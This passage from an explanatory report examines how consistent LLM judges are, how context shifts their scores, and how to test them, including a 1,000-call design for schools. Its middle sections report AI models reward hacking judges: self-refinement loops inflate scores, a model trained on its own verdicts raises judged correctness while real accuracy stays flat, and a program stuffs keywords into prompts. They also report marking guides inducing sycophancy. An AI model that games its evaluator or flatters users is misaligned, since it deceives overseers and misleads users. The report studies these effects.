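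Researchers disagree about how much noise reinforcement learning can tolerate. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes earlier work in which models improved even though up to 40% of their rewards were flipped at random. It found that two techniques for stabilizing training did no better than ordinary GRPO on a dataset with real errors. The two sides partly answer different questions, because a model can improve on its starting point and still end up worse than it would have with clean rewards. Real errors may also be less random than simulated ones, since a wrong answer key is wrong every time the question comes up.

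An error also doesn't average out if it favors a recognizable kind of answer. Suppose a judge scores each group in one conversation and gives later answers 0.25 points less. If the order is random, long and short answers lose points equally often. But if a program always sends the shortest answer first, long answers lose points in every group, and the model learns to write short ones. This is a prediction from the formula, and no published experiment appears to have trained models on rewards from the same judge with different earlier verdicts in its context.

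### Does a more consistent judge train a better model?

Some developers avoid judges because their scores are noisy. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) left them out of its training rewards after finding that win rates typically varied by more than 20% of their average between repeated trials. This was a design decision, not a comparison of models trained with and without a judge.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the link between a judge's consistency and the model it trains. They trained two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They varied how the judges gave their verdicts and had a stronger model grade the results.

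Judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 usually agreed with themselves more than judges that answered true or false. Training with them produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, though they were not consistently more accurate. Ratings also produced fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from ties, so the better training results may have had little to do with consistency.

Another comparison counts against consistency as the main explanation. Judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable, but training with them produced the best model in 3 of 16 settings. Training with judges that gave a verdict and then explained it produced the best model in 12, counting ties. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

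Checking all the criteria in one prompt made judges' scores less repeatable in seven of eight settings, and training on those scores produced the better model in only 6 of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge more likely to mark a criterion as met. A long list of rules similarly made judges more lenient in the study by Liao and colleagues.

The travel-planning study also compared rewards by training a model on each. Its own method, which scores each traveler's satisfaction separately and fixes each traveler's weight in advance, produced plans with an average utility of 7.07, compared with 6.50 for a judge that gave one overall score. Stability alone can't explain the difference, because a fixed marking guide trained a slightly worse model (6.31) than the overall score did, even though the guide's scores varied only about half as much across rewrites of plans for eight travelers.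 The study's method also used software tools to check facts, which could have improved the rewards in other ways.

### When a model learns what the judge likes

A judge's errors matter more when outputs are revised or trained to raise its scores. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this without changing any weights. GPT-3.5 played both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and gave feedback, the author revised the essay, and they repeated this five times. The judge could see one or three earlier rounds. For comparison, human experts and a second copy of the judge scored each draft on its own.

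The judge in the loop gave the revised essays much higher scores than the experts did, and the experts' scores fell in the last round. The judge that saw each draft alone gave scores close to the experts'. Both judges were the same model scoring the same drafts, so the gap between them is a context shift. But the earlier rounds contained drafts, feedback and scores, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these raised the later scores.

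The gap with the experts was clear only when author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both to misread the marking guide in the same way. Each setting had only 23 essays, so the lack of a significant gap in the other settings is weak evidence that none existed. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and both models are now long out of date.

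Later experiments showed that a judge can be exploited even without a growing conversation. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to math problems. The share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while its real accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training on the judge's verdicts caused this inflation, because in a control experiment that rewarded only answers matching the correct one, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's verdicts barely changed.

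*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a program rewrote a prompt to get better scores from a judge. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, so the program added a stock introduction full of them to every explanation.

The marking guide can also teach a model to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that tended to make judges favor sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one guide that rewarded it and one that rewarded its opposite. The guide for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate" users' views. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each guide.

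After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10, and its direction was the same for all 20 values. This is good evidence that a judge's instructions can cause sycophancy, but the effect was small even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the gap varied from value to value.

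### When does sycophancy appear during training?

Many researchers blame sycophancy on training with human preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. The models first learn to predict text, then learn from example answers and then from ranked pairs of answers. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also have a last stage that rewards answers a program can check.

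The three tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer after an objection, agrees with the user's opinions, or flatters and validates the user in personal matters:

| Test | Model | After text prediction | After example answers | After ranked pairs | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
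| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social flattery | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Training on ranked pairs raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The four increases averaged 4.2 points. The largest increase after training on example answers came from OLMo 3's last stage, which rewarded checkable answers instead of human approval.

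Human preferences may still have had an indirect effect. Much of the example data came from more advanced models that had already been through preference training, so the smaller models could have copied sycophancy from them.

The study also doesn't test what happens when a model trains on scores from a reward model that favors agreement. All three models learned directly from ranked pairs, without a separate reward model. The study's results are therefore compatible with Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's analysis, in which rewards amplify agreement that the starting model already shows. Yang and colleagues did find some pressure toward agreement. They identified a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy, and the preferred answers activated it more strongly than the rejected ones in all three model families.

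## How can a judge be tested and made more consistent?

A school can test its judge with about 1,000 calls to the model. The procedure has eight steps:

1. State the decision that the scores serve. A school with a pass mark needs to know how many students would pass in one context and fail in another. A contest needs only a ranking, so it can ignore a shift that affects every entry equally.
2. Choose the items and have people score them. Clearly weak and clearly excellent essays show whether the judge can tell them apart, while essays near the pass mark show how often decisions change. An essay that already gets a 10 can't go any higher, so a set of mostly excellent essays would hide upward shifts.
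3. List the contexts that occur in use. Chat logs, or the prompts that the school's software builds, show what the judge sees besides the essay.
4. Fix the model version, the settings and the instructions. Use the model's full name, and switch off memory features and any reuse of stored answers.
5. Set the tolerances before collecting any scores, for example an average shift of at most half a point. It is too easy to decide afterwards that whatever shift turned up is acceptable. Also decide how to treat replies that contain no readable score.
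6. Score every item in every context several times. Each call starts a new conversation, into which the software puts the same prepared history.
7. Shuffle the calls. If all the harsh histories ran in the morning and all the fresh contexts in the evening, a change in the provider's service at noon would look like a context shift.
8. Analyze the results by item. Average the repeats for each essay in each context, then subtract the essay's average in a fresh context.

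For the second step, Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests about 10 passes and 20 fails, including obvious and subtle failures. If the set has many borderline items, decisions will change more often in the test than in practice. Suppose half the test essays are borderline, and a new context changes 30% of decisions on these and 2% on the rest. Overall, 16% of the test decisions change, but if only a tenth of the school's essays are borderline, about 5% of its decisions would change.

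*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software from the research institute RAND that runs configurable stress tests on any judge and marking guide.

### A design with 1,000 calls

Suppose the school picks 40 essays and five contexts, and scores each essay five times in each context on a scale from 1 to 10. That makes 40 × 5 × 5, or 1,000 calls. The contexts are:

- a fresh context
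- a harsh history, in which the judge has failed nearly all of ten earlier essays
- a generous history, in which the same ten essays got high scores
- a low earlier score, such as "An earlier attempt scored 3"
- a favorable self-rating, such as "I'd give it a 9"

When both histories use the same ten essays, they differ only in their verdicts. In real use, harsh verdicts usually follow weak essays, so a school that cares only about its own situation could take both histories from its logs instead.

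If the shifts for the 40 essays have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the 95% interval for the average shift is plus or minus

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{40}} = 0.25$$

Some of that 0.8 is repeat noise. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two averages of five scores varies by about 0.44 through chance alone. Real differences in how the essays react to the context then have a standard deviation of 0.67. With these values, the same 1,000 calls could buy several other designs:

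| Essays | Repeats in each context | 95% interval for the average shift | 95% interval for one essay's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | ±0.17 | ±1.9 |
| 100 | 2 | ±0.19 | ±1.4 |
| 40 | 5 | ±0.25 | ±0.9 |
| 20 | 10 | ±0.32 | ±0.6 |

More essays give a better estimate of the average shift, but the school can't measure repeat noise if it scores each essay only once in each context. People also have to score every essay. Forty essays with five repeats is a reasonable compromise, though it is too small to show which essays' scores shifted.

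A common mistake is to treat the 200 scores in each context as separate pieces of evidence, as though the school had tested 200 essays. This would shrink the interval to ±0.17. With 100 repeats per essay, it would shrink the interval to ±0.04, but the correct figure is ±0.21.

The school also compares four contexts with the fresh one, so it has four chances of a false alarm. If no context had any effect, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero could be as high as about 19%. Widening each interval to ±0.32 limits that chance to 5%.

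### Reporting noise, shifts and changed decisions

The school should report three measures separately instead of combining them into a single "consistency" figure, because each calls for a different response. The first is repeat noise, given as a standard deviation in points. The second is the average shift in each context, along with how much the shift varies between essays, since large shifts in opposite directions can average to zero. The third is the share of decisions that change.

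Repeat noise also changes decisions, so the last figure needs a baseline. Suppose an essay's chances of a 6, 7 or 8 are 20%, 50% and 30% in a fresh context, and 50%, 40% and 10% after harsh verdicts. With a pass mark of 7, its pass rate falls from 80% to 50%. A fresh run and a run after harsh verdicts lead to different decisions 50% of the time, but two fresh runs do so 32% of the time. The drop in the pass rate is a clearer sign of the context's effect, because noise alone would not raise or lower the pass rate on average.

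The results of the whole test might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Context | Average shift (95% interval) | Decisions that differ from a fresh run | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | baseline | 12% | baseline |
| Harsh history | +0.35 (0.10 to 0.60) | 15% | +7 |
| Generous history | +0.10 (−0.15 to 0.35) | 13% | +2 |
| Low earlier score | −0.80 (−1.05 to −0.55) | 24% | −16 |
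| Favorable self-rating | +0.20 (−0.05 to 0.45) | 13% | +4 |

With a tolerance of half a point, the effects of the generous history and the self-rating are acceptable because their intervals fall entirely within the limit. The effect of the low earlier score is unacceptable because its interval falls entirely outside it. The harsh history clearly raises scores, but the test is too small to show whether it raises them by more than half a point.

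An interval that includes zero does not show that a context's effect is small enough to accept. A test with ten essays would have intervals of about ±0.5 points and would miss many real shifts. The tolerance must also suit the size of the test. This design could rarely confirm that a shift is below 0.25 points, so a school that needs such a strict limit should use at least 160 essays, which would halve the intervals.

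### More scores, clearer criteria or a reference example?

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, compared four ways of improving a judge without retraining it. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each question with one correct or preferred answer and three worse ones. Each judge scored every answer separately from 1 to 10, and was marked right on an example only if it scored the best answer higher than the other three, so a tie counted as wrong. All the judges ran at a temperature of 1 with reasoning switched off.

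The first technique was to average eight scores. The second was to add one sentence to the instructions about what matters for that type of question, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer for math. The third was to show the judge another question with an answer and its score as an example. The fourth was to use a small model for most answers and a larger one for those where the small model's scores varied.

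Costs are relative to one score per answer from GPT-5.4:

| Method | Judge | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, added criterion | GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Eight scores | GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight scores, reference example | GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 5.6 |
| Eight scores, added criterion | GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Eight scores, added criterion | GPT-5.4 mini | 81.5% | 1.2 |
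| Eight scores, added criterion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Eight scores cost five times as much as one because the provider charges for the input once. Three scores reached 78.4%, about two thirds of the gain. A small model with eight scores and a criterion was the cheapest good option, matching eight plain scores from GPT-5.4 at about a quarter of the price.

Using the larger model only for uncertain answers did not improve results enough to justify its cost. One version reached 74.9% at a cost of 1.6, while GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% at a cost of 1.2 by scoring every answer eight times. The variation in a judge's scores did not predict its mistakes well, so the software often called the larger model for answers that didn't need it.

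The paper's headline gain of 13.5 points compares Haiku 4.5 using both techniques with a single score from a different model, Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 itself gained 11.9 points from using both. Some of this gain comes from breaking ties. Averages can be fractions, so 4.5% of examples ended in a tie with eight scores, compared with 20.4% with one. If the best answer was always one of two tied leaders, choosing between them at random would have raised the single-score result to at most 81.9%. That upper limit is as good as averaging eight scores, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain reflects better judgment.

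The added criteria raised GPT-5.4's single-score accuracy on math from 61.2% to 73.2%, but lowered Sonnet 4.6's from 75.3% to 68.1%. With eight scores, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 75.3%. A school should therefore test a new criterion on its own judge before using it.

### Did the reference examples help?

The reference examples made little difference. Lail and Markham tried four kinds with GPT-5.4:

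| Reference example | One score | Eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score per answer, all four kinds raised accuracy, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The single-score baseline has a margin of error of 2.1 points, so each gain is weak evidence on its own. With eight scores there was no real gain, and the example of a bad answer raised the cost by 12%.

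Examples marked by teachers might still help a school by correcting a judge that is too severe, which matters for a pass mark, but this experiment could not have detected that. The model itself scored the reference examples, so they contained no information about how strictly a person would mark. The benchmark also tests only which of four answers gets the highest score. The judge was shown the same reference example for all four, so if the example made it a point stricter on each answer, accuracy would stay the same.

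The study also provides little evidence about conversations. Apart from the reference examples, every score came from a fresh context, so the gains from averaging show only how averaging affects noise between repeated scores.

### What would Google's audit catch?

In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes the parts as scoring the same output repeatedly, comparing the judge with human experts, and using several judges.

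Repeated scoring measures only the random variation between repeats. A judge that takes off 0.8 points whenever it sees a low earlier score would still do well on this test if that score appeared in all of the prompts or none. Google treats large swings as a sign that the marking guide is too ambiguous, which is worth checking, but a borderline essay can get unstable scores even with a clear guide.

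Comparing the judge with experts can reveal a shift in its scores if the test uses the same context as real marking. If the school tests its judge in fresh contexts and then marks thirty essays in one conversation, the test won't detect any effect of earlier verdicts on later ones. Testing the judge in the long conversation may show poor agreement with the experts, but the school won't know whether the conversation or the judge itself caused it.

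The third part has two versions. In one, a separate judge scores each criterion, which prevents the order of the criteria, or the scores on other criteria, from affecting the result. This is the only context effect that the method addresses directly. In the other, at least two models score the same output and the team looks for disagreement. This reveals a context shift only when it affects the models' scores differently, because two judges whose scores both fell by half a point would still agree. Scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B would probably diverge after a low earlier score, since only Claude's scores fell much in the anchoring experiment.

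Lagonsin's account includes no test that varies the earlier turns, the visible scores or the user's remarks. The five-context design would add such a test.

A separate Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, also recommends running identical inputs several times and sets a target of "zero variance", which is unrealistic for many judges, even at a temperature of zero. The guide's final test uses 15 to 20 new samples that experts have labeled. If the judge and the experts agree on 18 out of 20, with about half passes and half fails, Cohen's kappa is 0.80, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 1. The guide's minimum for agreement among the experts is 0.61, so a test this small can't show whether the judge meets even that standard.

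### Which remedy fixes which error?

The remedies are not interchangeable, since most of them address only one kind of error:

| Remedy | Repeat noise | Context shift | Wrong severity in a fresh context | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context for every item | No effect | Removes the effect of earlier turns | No effect | Sends the marking guide again with every item |
| Removing earlier scores, attempt numbers, names and remarks | No effect | Removes the effect of that information | No effect | May remove relevant facts |
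| Balanced order | Reduces it only through the extra runs | Cancels shifts that are equal and opposite | No effect | At least twice as many calls |
| Averaging repeated scores | Reduces it | No effect | No effect | More calls |
| Warnings | No effect | Unreliable | No effect | A few extra words |
| Scored reference examples | Little evidence of an effect | Adds context of its own | May help if people set the scores | Longer prompts |

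Using a fresh context for each score and removing unneeded information should come first because these steps remove the cause of the shift. A school can do this with software that sends the judge only the marking guide and the essay. Anything relevant that a student has mentioned, such as a 500-word limit, can go into the instructions in neutral wording.

Balancing the order of items is useful when the judge has to see several together, and Williams squares balance it most evenly. The benefit depends on how large the order effect is. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine methods of reducing bias across five judges and found a position bias of at most 0.04. Style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and changing the order does not reduce it.

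Warnings gave mixed results in the anchoring experiment, so they are a last resort for remarks that software can't remove, such as a plea in the middle of an essay. A school should test any warning on essays with and without the unwanted remark.

Averaging over different judges can reduce differences in severity, but less so when the judges make the same mistakes. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

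$$n_{effective} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

When a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts over repeated runs, the rule for combining the verdicts matters as much as the number of runs. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI products for teachers, dealt with judges that raised far too many false alarms. The company began to flag an output only if the judge failed it on every run. It also chose a suitable model for each of its 21 judges and made the marking guides less strict. After these changes, confirmed false alarms fell by 99%, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%.

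The company made all three changes, so these figures don't show how much the repeated runs contributed. The softer guides also changed the standard itself, which is different from making the judge more consistent. If an output fails only when all three runs fail it, and the runs' errors are independent, a judge that wrongly fails a good output 10% of the time in a single run would do so only 0.1% of the time. But if each run catches a real failure 90% of the time, all three catch it only 73% of the time. MagicSchool's judges still caught every case in a set of egregious failures, which is reassuring about the worst outputs but not about subtler ones.

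In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked feedback for errors. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when as few as four models objected cut the worst-case error to 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote.

### Why human validation is still necessary

If MagicSchool had used AICET's rule, it would have had even more false alarms. A developer can't choose between rules by repeating runs, because a judge can consistently fail too many outputs or too few. The choice requires comparing the judge's verdicts with those of people who know the subject.

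If an essay averages 7.1 in a fresh context and 6.6 after harsh verdicts, the judge is inconsistent, but the test doesn't show which score is closer to the right one. Fresh contexts are a sensible default because every student gets the same treatment, but a judge can still be consistently too severe in them.

Comparisons between a judge and human experts should correct for chance agreement. Suppose 90% of feedback is valid, and a judge accepts 96% of the valid feedback and rejects 25% of the invalid, roughly as in AICET's study. It agrees with the experts 89% of the time, slightly less than the 90% it would reach by accepting everything, and its kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.25.

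Human scores need testing too. Chrome for Developers recommends three or more experts, and suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% of the samples a week later, without seeing the first labels. If the expert's two sets of labels differ, the marking guide probably needs work before anyone can use it to test a judge. The essays experts have just read may also affect their scores, so each expert should get the essays in a different random order.

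A judge needs to be validated again if the model, the instructions or the students' work changes. After a model update, the school can repeat the 200 fresh-context calls from its original test and compare the averages, but it also needs human scores for some new essays. Netflix uses a judge to check AI-written explanations of its recommendations, and according to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), people there score about 300 of these explanations again every week. If the judge has drifted from their verdicts, the team adjusts its marking guide, and a person has to approve the change. With 90% agreement, 300 items give a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. A sudden fall to 80% would be noticeable, but a decline of one point a week would take more than a month to become clear.
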